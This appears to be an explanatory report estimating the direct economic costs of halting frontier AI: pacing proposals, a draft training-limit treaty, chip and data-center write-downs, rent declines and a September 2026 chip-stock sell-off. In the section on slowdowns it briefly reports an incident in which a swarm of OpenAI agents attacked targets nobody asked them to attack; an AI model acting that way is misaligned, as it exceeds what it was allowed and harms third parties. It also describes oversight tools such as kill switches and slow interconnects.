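# The direct economic costs of halting frontier AI development

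## What would a halt stop, and what would keep running?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, do that work, and they and their suppliers have invested very large sums in the chips and buildings it requires. Some researchers, campaigners and politicians want governments to slow or stop it. They fear that people will lose control of AI systems, that criminals or states will use them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or that AI will put many people out of work. A halt is any government-imposed stop to frontier AI development. Whatever dangers it averted, a halt would cost owners, lenders and employees value and income that they have today. How much they would lose depends first on which machines have to stop, and the proposals differ greatly on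 that.

### Chips, data centers and their owners

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training creates or improves the model by adjusting those numbers repeatedly until the output gets better. Inference runs the finished model for users, for instance to answer a question typed into ChatGPT. Both can use the same chips, but training a model takes far more of them than running one copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) for training, and that a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run a copy. Inference also fills data centers, because a company with millions of customers runs many copies at once.

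AI chips are specialised and expensive. NVIDIA's H100, one of the most common in mid-2025, cost around $30,000 and drew about as much power as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of such chips and draw as much electricity as a small city, so they need heavy transmission lines and elaborate cooling. Owners can use the chips for physics or weather simulation, but AI accounts for the vast majority of their use, so a data center that lost its AI work in a halt mostly could not replace it with other work.

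Four groups of companies have a stake in this equipment. The chipmakers are at the start of the supply chain. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. The hyperscalers (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and a few others) are very large cloud and internet companies that build most AI data centers, partly for their own use and partly to rent out. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that rent out AI chips and have usually borrowed heavily to buy them. AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train models and sell access to them, largely using chips that other companies own. The groups overlap, since Alphabet and Meta also develop frontier models.

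The same law would therefore affect hyperscalers and neoclouds quite differently, because a hyperscaler has income from other businesses, while a neocloud has only one kind of asset and has borrowed heavily against it.

### Slowdown: development at a lower pace

In a slowdown, development continues at a deliberately lower pace. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed one in September 2026, which he called "pacing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for it because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He proposed three steps: each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards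 and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevents this; and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

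Pacing is not strictly a halt. Amodei wrote that it does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he also asked for legislation, and a legally required slowdown belongs alongside the stricter measures, at the cheap end of the range.

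Amodei wants a law that imposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. During that period, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. He would have regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety, rather than cap computing power. He named no values for the thresholds. As a voluntary first step, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

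During a waiting period, chips keep running, and a developer can still serve customers, test models and do safety research. The cost comes from delay, because income from the next model arrives later while interest and rent are due as before. Amodei believes that developers would lose no commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown. That is plausible among the companies, since all would wait together, but it would not help a lender who was counting on next year's revenue.

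In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan discuss an open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies. The signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. These tools would make it possible to slow down, but would cost the industry very little until somebody used them.

### Training halt: no larger models, existing ones keep running

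A training halt bans training above a set amount of computation but lets existing models run. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI's staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it soon. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, each with a veto, and the restrictions could last for decades.

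The draft's core provisions limit the size of training runs, measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) they use. One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nobody may train an existing model further. This limit keeps developers from upgrading the models they had before the treaty.
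- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a new training run needs the written approval of American and Chinese inspectors on the site, and may use only techniques from an approved list.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

These numbers are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the ceiling, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed it. Scher and colleagues deliberately left a margin for better algorithms, which let developers get more capability from the same computation. An H100 chip working at half its peak speed performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen of them need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. At the same speed, 100,000 of them would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in under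 three hours, so a data center built for months-long frontier training would have almost no work of that kind left to do.

The treaty's other articles cover the equipment. Within 120 days each country would have to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into declared, monitored sites. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Chip production could continue only where inspectors can track each new chip from the factory to a declared site. Sales would normally be allowed between member countries but not to outsiders. The treaty's governing council could also limit yearly output to replacements for ageing chips and "modest expansion for approved applications".

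Using that last power to impose a cap would end the fast growth that chipmakers have planned for, even if every factory stayed open and every existing chip kept running.

Running existing models would remain legal throughout. So would training narrow systems that the coalition's technical body judges safe, such as those for self-driving cars or medicine, in some cases even above the ceiling. The limits would come with a ban on research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, because better algorithms would otherwise soon make small training runs dangerous. ChatGPT users would notice little at first. Developers could keep selling their existing models, but not large improvements on them.

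### Compute shutdown: the chips go off

In a compute shutdown, governments switch off or confiscate AI chips, so existing models stop running too. The researchers at MIRI do not want this outcome, but their draft treaty requires owners to power off their chips if the coalition's technical body concludes that its monitoring cannot give enough assurance about how the chips are being used. Inspectors would then verify that the chips stay off. Barnett describes the same step as a last resort for rival states that do not trust each other's monitoring, and says it would eliminate the economic benefits of continued inference and make restraint much more costly.

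Whether a halt is moderately expensive or ruinous could depend on whether inspectors can tell training from inference. In mid-2025, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the tools by readiness in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They saw no technological hurdle to controls on a whole data center, such as kill switches or limits on the connections between chips. They gave the lowest grade to controls inside the chip or in software, which lacked even functional prototypes. A year later Barnett wrote that such mechanisms still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Inspectors could also use a cruder method to preserve inference, which is to require slow cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does, so slow cables would leave the chips fit for inference only. It is unclear whether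 rival governments would trust this method, given what they believe is at stake.

Existing services could also be shut down for reasons other than distrust. The MIRI draft permits inference because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI's growing ability to build its successors was the main driver of faster progress. If he is right, a government that imposed the same treaty now would have more reason to supervise inference, which is much harder to supervise than training because a model can run on so few chips. The longer governments wait, the less safe it is to assume that a training halt would leave all existing services running.

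### A ban on building data centers is something else

American politicians have discussed a moratorium on building new data centers, which would differ from a halt because existing data centers could keep training and running models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced that he would introduce legislation for such a moratorium. He spoke of workers losing their jobs to AI, harm to mental health and to children, and the possibility that people could lose control of superintelligent machines.

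ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, opposes a moratorium on data center construction. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour set out the group's position. They argue that a construction ban would not stop companies from pursuing superintelligence, because companies could keep training in their existing data centers, build new ones abroad, or spend the money on better algorithms. To show how much algorithms can help, they cite figures from Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI: the language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, and an equivalent now costs about $73. They also call a purely American ban unilateral disarmament, because computing power also serves the military, science and the economy, and China would have no reason to follow. They would accept a country banning superintelligence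 itself on its own, but for chips and data centers they want international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

Their argument is strong against the idea that a moratorium would stop frontier AI, but weaker against the idea that it would slow development, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. A defender of Sanders's plan could be content with a slowdown.

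The two measures also hurt different people. A construction moratorium would hurt builders, equipment suppliers and anyone who has paid for land and power connections, while owners of finished data centers might gain because their capacity would become scarcer. A training halt would leave construction legal but remove part of the reason to build.

### Four terms for counting the losses

A direct cost is a loss on existing capital, loans or jobs. If a neocloud can repay only 70 cents of each dollar it borrowed, the 30 cents the lender loses are a direct cost. A forgone benefit is a gain that future AI would have brought, such as a medicine that researchers would have found with a better model but instead find ten years later or never. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, the forgone benefit of a long halt might dwarf the direct costs,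 but it is a separate sum, and estimates of it are much more speculative.

A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value before the end of its planned life because of a change in law, technology or demand. Suppose a company pays $100 million for chips it plans to use for five years, and after one year a training halt takes away its only customer. Other customers will rent the chips for inference, but at half the old price. The chips work as well as before, but they are worth far less, so the company must write them down, which means lowering their value in its accounts.

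Sunk costs are what an owner has spent and cannot get back. Suppose a company has spent $60 million on a half-built data center and has $40 million still to pay. If the finished building would bring in only $30 million after a halt, the company would lose less by stopping, because the $60 million is gone either way. For the same reason, the cost of a halt depends on the value the assets would have kept without it, not on the total of past spending. If the building would have brought in only $30 million anyway, because customers had lost interest, the halt did not reduce its value.

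Investors can also lose money on equipment that a halt doesn't restrict. Barnett notes that companies are building data centers on the assumption that AI will keep getting more capable. A halt would remove that assumption, so even chips that kept running existing models would lose some of their value.

The table follows from the terms of the three measures and shows which direct costs each can cause.

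| What people could lose | Slowdown | Training halt | Compute shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of chips and data centers in use | Little; the chips stay busy | The part that served training, unless inference can fill it | Nearly all of the chips' value; buildings and power connections keep some |
| Value of half-built data centers | Some, through delay | Much, through cancellation | Most, unless owners find another use |
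| Chipmakers' sales | Some growth | Most growth, if governments cap output | Almost all sales of AI chips |
| Income from existing models | None | None at first; less if monitoring restricts the chips | All of it |
| Shares and loans | Some share value | Share value, and loans that rest on growth | Share value, and most loans against AI chips |
| Jobs | Few | Frontier research, construction, chip supply | The same, and jobs at firms that depend on AI services |

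The middle column is the least certain. After a training halt, owners could still legally use their chips for inference, so their losses would depend on how much inference customers buy from models that no longer improve much.

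## How much of the data-center and chip investment would be written off?

If frontier AI development were halted, much of the industry's equipment would be very new, because the largest buyers have tripled their annual spending in two years. Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at roughly $230 billion in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total of the four companies' own forecasts for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, of which they had spent over $515 billion by the end of September.

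Fitzgerald found no numerical guidance for 2027, only statements such as Amazon's that it expects to spend "meaningfully more". Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects the hyperscalers to spend $1 trillion that year, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Bank of America thinks the total could reach $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Colette Kress of NVIDIA predicted about $1.3 trillion for the five largest, according to *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an article on the German investor site aktiencheck, though NVIDIA sells the chips and so has an interest in high forecasts.

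Smaller buyers add to this. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), on the same site, lists current annual spending plans of $92.5 billion at Oracle, $85.6 billion at SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI), and $38 billion and $27 billion at the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, respectively.

### What the money bought

Most of the investment goes to chips and the servers around them. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years, presumably with electrical and cooling equipment at the short end and buildings at the long end. Microsoft put about 75% of its capex into short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to a report on the Taiwanese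 news site 聯合新聞網, *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

These figures allow a rough estimate of the value of the assets at risk. If 65% of the four companies' spending from 2024 to 2026 bought equipment that loses its value evenly over six years, the rest bought buildings and power equipment with an average life of 25 years, and spending was spread evenly within each year, then at the end of 2026 the short-lived equipment would be worth about $710 billion and the rest about $450 billion, for a total of about $1.16 trillion.

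The estimate leaves out everything the four companies bought before 2024 and all spending by other companies. It also includes some spending that has little to do with AI, since about a third of Amazon's capex in the third quarter fell outside its cloud business. These errors partly offset each other, so $1 trillion is a reasonable round figure, but the true figure could easily be a third higher or lower. It is also growing fast, and if the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, the same calculation gives about $1.9 trillion by the end of that year.

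### How long a chip keeps its value

The six-year life is controversial. Companies spread a machine's cost over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation, so assuming a longer life lowers each year's expense and raises profit. Meta cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion when it lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years that January (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, thinks the economic life of an AI chip is closer to two or three years (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *Michael Burry Says ‘You Could Have Heard It First’*). He estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

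The chips last much longer than Burry's two or three years. Zeoli notes that Google's cloud business retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. At one American supercomputing center, technicians replaced only 0.36% of the A100 chips and 0.82% of the H100s per year. But Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that a chip can be economically obsolete while it still runs, because newer chips do the same work for less money.

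The dispute over chip life has a modest effect on the cost of a halt. Assuming that chips last three years instead of six lowers the estimate above from $1.16 trillion to about $990 billion, because most of the chips are so new that they keep much of their value even under Burry's assumption.

The loss also depends on how much a chip has already earned. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, and he assumes about $12,000 in each of the next three. By the end of the third year, it had earned more than one and a half times its price. A law that switched the chip off then would take away about $36,000 of expected income, but the owner would still have made a profit.

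Write-downs would be a poor measure of the loss, as the same chip illustrates. After three of its six years, its value in the accounts is $20,000. Under the American rule, Rajgopal explains, a company writes equipment down only if the total cash it expects from using and eventually selling it, with no discount for waiting, is less than its value in the accounts. The company must then write it down to what a buyer would pay. If a halt cut the chip's remaining income by 30%, to about $25,000, the owner would lose almost $11,000 but record no write-down. If the income fell by half, to $18,000, the owner would have to write the chip down immediately. Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets rather than single chips, so strong earnings elsewhere in a group could hide a loss for some time.

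A halt could even slow the depreciation of existing chips. They lose value mainly because better ones keep coming out, and a treaty that limited new chip production would reduce that competition.

### How much of the work is training?

Figures for individual developers suggest that a training halt would idle most of their computing power. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers and at most 7% to serving free users, while at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models. OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

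Both figures describe one developer's use of the chips it rents. The share used for frontier R&D is much lower across all AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Other chips rank posts and advertisements, run freely available models or do scientific work. If the five used just under half and put between 50% and 75% of that into R&D, frontier R&D took roughly a quarter to a little over a third of the world's AI computing power. If their share was well below half, it took less.

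That range may be out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the industry as a whole. A treaty with a ceiling as low as the one in Scher and colleagues' draft would also stop training at many smaller developers. A strict training halt would free perhaps 30% of AI computing, though that figure is only a guess.

A law that banned only large training runs would free much less. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D spending on computing in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. Most of OpenAI's other R&D computing went to experiments, many of which would be small enough to remain legal. But companies run such experiments largely to build bigger models, so they would give up many of them once bigger models were illegal. The draft treaty would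 also ban some of that research outright.

### What happens to rents when training stops

Most of the chips freed by a halt could serve customers. In a filing quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), Anthropic says it treats its NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips as "a single, fungible pool". It moves computing power between research and customers as it sees fit. The network is harder to reuse because inference doesn't need the fastest connections between tens of thousands of chips, and a company that paid for those connections would recover little of their cost. Anthropic similarly warns investors that it may be left with poorly suited infrastructure if its needs change.

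Today's chip rents are a poor guide to rents after a halt. Chips are scarce now, and Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it can supply. By Zeoli's figures, the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been the year before. But Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves caused the shortage by renting so much. A training halt would remove a large part of their need for rented chips, and inference might not absorb all the chips this would free.

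Rental prices would fall first for the chips freed from training, then for the rest. Cloud companies with idle machines would lower their hourly price to fill them, and customers elsewhere would ask for the same price when their contracts ran out. Within a year or two, most owners would be earning less, including those whose chips had never been used for training.

How much less each chip would earn depends on how much more customers buy when the price drops. Gan cites short-run estimates for language models in which a 10% price cut raises sales volume by slightly more than 10%, so total spending hardly changes. Suppose 30 of every 100 AI chips are used for frontier R&D, and a halt moves them to the other work that the remaining 70 already do. Customers would then spend about as much on 100 chips as they used to spend on 70, so each chip would earn about 30% less.

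This calculation is crude. The price of a model covers more than the rent of chips, and Gan notes that customers may respond more strongly to lower prices in the long run, which would make the fall smaller. The fall could also be larger if companies have been signing up for AI services expecting better models that a halt would prevent.

A 30% fall would take the hourly rent of an H100 on a one-year contract from $2.35 to about $1.65, slightly below its low point of October 2025. Owners would still lose less by running the chips than by switching them off, because the rent would exceed the cash cost of running them. Zeoli puts that cost at about $0.40 an hour for an older chip, the A100, and uses the same figure for the H100. So a training halt would probably leave few chips idle, and owners would lose money mainly through lower rents.

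### A formula for the loss

A simple formula puts these pieces together:

loss = K × [(1 − r) + r × d]

K is the value the equipment would have had without the halt, not what its owners paid for it. r is the share of that equipment that still does paid work after the halt, either because it moved to another use or because it was already in a permitted one. The remaining share, 1 − r, stands idle, and the formula counts its whole value as lost. d is the fall in the rental value (earnings after running costs) of the equipment that keeps working.

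If the equipment is worth $1 trillion (K), 90% of it stays in use (r = 0.9), and the equipment in use loses 30% of its value (d = 0.3), the total loss is $370 billion. The idle tenth accounts for $100 billion of that, and the fall in value of the rest accounts for $270 billion.

The table applies the formula to each kind of halt, with K set at $1 trillion. The values of r and d are illustrative, not forecasts.

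| Kind of halt | r | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown, with all chips in use and slightly weaker demand | 1 | 0.05 | $50 billion |
| Training halt, strong demand for inference | 0.95 | 0.15 | $193 billion |
| Training halt, middle case | 0.9 | 0.3 | $370 billion |
| Training halt, weak demand for inference | 0.7 | 0.6 | $720 billion |
| Compute shutdown | 0 | – | $1 trillion, less scrap value |

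The difference between a training halt and a compute shutdown lies in r, which governments largely determine when they decide whether the chips may run. Within a training halt, d matters more. If r stays at 0.9, raising d from 0.1 to 0.6 increases the loss from $190 billion to $640 billion. If d stays at 0.3, raising r from 0.8 to 1 reduces the loss only from $440 billion to $300 billion. The two also depend on each other, because owners fill idle chips by cutting prices, so a high r with a low d requires customers who want the extra capacity.

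When rents fall, net income (rent minus running costs) falls by a larger percentage, because running costs stay the same. If the hourly rent of an H100 drops by 30%, from $2.35 to $1.65, net income after $0.40 of running costs drops by 36%. Using 36% for d raises the loss in the middle case from $370 billion to about $425 billion. Net income from old chips would fall most. For an A100 that rents for $1.30 an hour, the same 30% drop in rent would cut net income by 43%.

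For a compute shutdown, $1 trillion is probably too high, since K also includes buildings and power connections, which make up about 39% of the total by the estimate above. If a third of their value survived because other businesses could use the sites, the loss would be $870 billion. Burry doubts that such reuse would be easy, because the buildings are highly specialised, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Hyperscalers Are Hiding $3 Trillion In AI Liabilities*. But a site with a large power connection would still be valuable wherever electricity is scarce.

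### Delay, unfinished sites and cancelled orders

The formula covers equipment that is already in use. For a data center that opens late, the best estimate comes from a Carnegie Endowment financial model in *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which covers a 100-megawatt American data center with a twelve-year life. Opening it a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of its life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion, and opening it three months late costs about $178 million. Most of the loss comes from revenue that is worth less because it arrives later, and from capital that earns nothing in the meantime. *The Compute Coalition* describes its conclusions as tentative and its trends as more reliable than any single figure.

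The 5.5% loss is modest because builders install the chips last, and little money may be tied up in the site before then. A shutdown after opening would be much more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such a site, when new and at full capacity, would bring in nearly $200 million a month. Turning the chips off for a year would forgo up to $2.4 billion in revenue, over four times the cost of opening a year late, and the chips would be a year older when they came back on.

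Owners could also lose less on half-built sites because chips and servers are installed last. If these make up 65% to 75% of the planned cost, a company that cancels a site before they arrive loses at most the other 25% to 35%, and less if it can sell the land and the power connection. Burry counts more than $400 billion of construction in progress at five hyperscalers. That money has already been spent, so it counts toward the stock at risk, valued at what the sites would have been worth without a halt. He suspects that some of it is for NVIDIA chips already in warehouses. If he is right, cancelling would save less, because some of the most expensive equipment has already arrived.

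At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of commitments for future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Asianet Newsable, counted about $3 trillion at nine companies, with $1.9 trillion in purchases and $1.2 trillion in leases not yet begun. These sums do not belong in K, mainly because most of the chips and buildings do not exist yet. If Alphabet cancels a chip that nobody has made, the supplier loses the profit on it, but the materials, electricity and labor can be used for something else. The $3 trillion total also probably includes some chips twice, because the nine companies include NVIDIA, Broadcom and AMD, which buy from suppliers to fill the hyperscalers' orders.

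However, many buyers cannot cancel. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's filing. Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX's AI business, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once an initial period ends in early 2027. It can end its largest contracts, with Broadcom, Google and Amazon, only after a default or serious breach. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, based on an earlier look at the prospectus, reported that Anthropic must pay about 80% of its planned spending whether or not it uses the capacity.

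None of the exit terms that Tom's Hardware lists refers to a change in the law, and a court's decision would be hard to predict if a government banned the work for which Anthropic had rented the chips. The ruling would determine whether Anthropic has to keep paying or the supplier loses the income, but their combined loss would be about the same unless the contract forced them to finish equipment that nobody needs. A government that imposed a halt could prevent this waste by making such orders easy to cancel, though suppliers would then want compensation.

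### The chip factories

Chipmakers would lose more from a cap on new chips than from any fall in rents. NVIDIA's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, including $60.1 billion from hyperscalers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows a cap under which factories would make little more than replacements for old chips.

Epoch AI's estimates show how severe such a limit would be. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. That total had tripled within the year, so 2025 sales were equivalent to about 13 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that new computing power grows about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, 2026 sales would be around 33 million and the stock at the end of the year 53 million. If chips last six years, replacing a sixth of that stock each year would take about 9 million, little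 more than a quarter of current production. Even fewer would be needed in the first years, because few chips would be old enough to replace.

NVIDIA designs its chips but doesn't manufacture them, so most of its loss would be profit on chips that are never made. TSMC and the makers of memory chips own factories that could lose value, and the trillion dollars used above does not include those factories. TSMC could switch some production lines to processors for phones and ordinary computers, but probably at lower prices, and equipment built specifically for AI chips would be harder to reuse. The same formula applies to a factory, with its own values of K, r and d.

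A cap on chip output would also help the owners of existing data centers by keeping rents up, at the chipmakers' expense. If new chips kept arriving at the present rate after a training halt, the glut would grow every quarter and rents would fall by well over 30%.

### Who gains when rents fall

An owner's loss need not be a loss to society. In the late 1990s telecom companies laid much more long-distance fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. Many of them went bankrupt after the crash of 2000 and 2001, and new owners bought cable for a small fraction of what it had cost to lay. Internet traffic later filled much of that cable. Feeley sees the same pattern in canals, railroads and the electric grid, where many of the original investors lost money on assets that worked for decades. If a company spends $100 million on a cable and sells it for $10 million, it loses $90 million, but the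 cable carries as much data as before and its new owner can afford to charge less.

By the same reasoning, only part of the $370 billion in the middle case is a true loss. The $100 billion of idle equipment is one, since nobody gets any use from it. The $270 billion from lower rents is largely a transfer. If 70% of the equipment served customers all along, $210 billion of the fall is on machines that keep doing the same work, and the money their owners lose goes to customers as lower prices or to AI companies as profit. The remaining $60 billion is on machines that moved from training to inference. Part of that reflects a less valuable use, and whatever the training would have produced is a forgone benefit.

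The comparison with fibre applies less well to chips. Cable could lie unused for ten years and still be good, and roughly the same is true of buildings and power connections, but chips lose their usefulness sooner. During a training halt, the chips would stay in use, so most of their value would pass to customers. After a compute shutdown of several years, a buyer who got them cheaply would own hardware near the end of its useful life.

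## How far would share prices fall, and what does the fall measure?

The four largest buyers own perhaps $1 trillion of AI equipment, and a training halt might erase a third of that value or somewhat more. Shareholders could lose many times as much, because the prices of shares like NVIDIA's and Alphabet's also include expected profits from chips and services that do not exist yet. No government has imposed a halt, so the size of the fall must be inferred. The best evidence comes from one trading day in September 2026 and from a private investor's model.

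### The sell-off of September 14, 2026

Amodei published his call for pacing on a Saturday, and Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed with him. On Monday, September 14, chip shares fell around the world. The PHLX chip index closed 5.9% lower, with NVIDIA down 3.4% and memory-chip maker Micron down more than 5%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese group that owns part of OpenAI, lost 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, closed 3.26% lower, with the country's two big chipmakers, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, down 6.35% and 4.05% respectively, according to The Korea Times' *KOSPI falls below 6,700 on AI growth, oil, rate concerns* (2026).

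Outside the chip industry the day was fairly calm. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, lost 0.48%, but about 13 of its members rose for every 10 that fell. An index of software companies, whose shares investors had been selling for fear of competition from AI, gained 3.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026).

The biggest buyers of chips also did well. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were all up that morning. Alphabet and Meta probably closed higher too, because they carry great weight in the S&P 500's communication services sector, which rose 2.79% that day (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, 2026). Microsoft's close is harder to infer because its sector, technology, also includes the chipmakers and fell 1.67%.

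### Why buyers of chips might gain

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if AI progress slows, the hyperscalers can stop building data centers and "just digest what they have". Their income would keep rising while their spending fell. He compared this to Amazon after the pandemic, when it built fewer warehouses, kept using the ones it had, and ended up with much more cash.

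Suppose a company earns $200 billion a year in cash and spends $180 billion on data centers, leaving $20 billion for its owners. Halving that spending would leave them $110 billion. Whether that makes them richer depends on what the cancelled data centers would have earned. If the cancelled $90 billion of construction would have brought in profits worth $120 billion today, the owners lose $30 billion, but if those profits would have been worth only $60 billion, they gain $30 billion. So when a company's shares rise on news of a slowdown, investors may have doubted that its data centers would pay for themselves.

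Such doubts were common before September. The Standard's *S&P 500, Nasdaq fall as megacap tech drags; Iran developments watched* quoted David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, who said in June that the companies "writing the checks" had lagged the market for most of the year, while those receiving them had done better. A hyperscaler that doubts its own spending may still hesitate to cut it alone, because customers could move to a rival with more capacity. A slowdown that bound everyone would remove that risk.

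Meta's rise has another possible explanation. The analyst Dan Ives thought that Meta and the software companies could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. A law that applied to all developers would remove that advantage.

A training halt would also hurt the hyperscalers more than the slowdown investors had in mind, because chip rents would fall while their purchase commitments remained. In The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026), Ipek Ozkardeskaya of the Swiss bank Swissquote asked who would pay for the leases, debt and power commitments if the race slowed. The gains of September 14 are not a forecast for a training halt.

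### Why the day's fall is hard to read

Prices alone cannot separate how likely investors thought a halt had become from how much they thought it would cost. Roughly:

fall in price = rise in the probability of a halt × loss if the halt happens

If investors thought a halt had become 10 percentage points more likely, a 5.9% fall in chip shares means they expected a halt to reduce those share prices by 59%. If they thought it had become 50 points more likely, the same fall means they expected a reduction of only about 12%.

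Investors had little reason to think a halt was close. Amodei had asked for a slowdown but had written that progress "will still seem fast". Luria pointed out that the developers had announced no moratorium on training. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that he expected no material slowdown. President Trump dismissed the risks and defended light regulation.

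Other news moved prices too. Altman had said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. That matters a great deal to SoftBank, so SoftBank's 11% loss is a poor measure of what investors feared from a slowdown. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, and higher yields make shares less attractive. Oil neared $110 a barrel, and RTTNews attributed much of the wider market's movement to it.

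But oil and interest rates do not explain the split between chipmakers and software companies. Higher yields should have hurt both, and the ten-year yield ended the day slightly lower, at 4.961%. Most of the chipmakers' fall probably came from the talk of slowing down.

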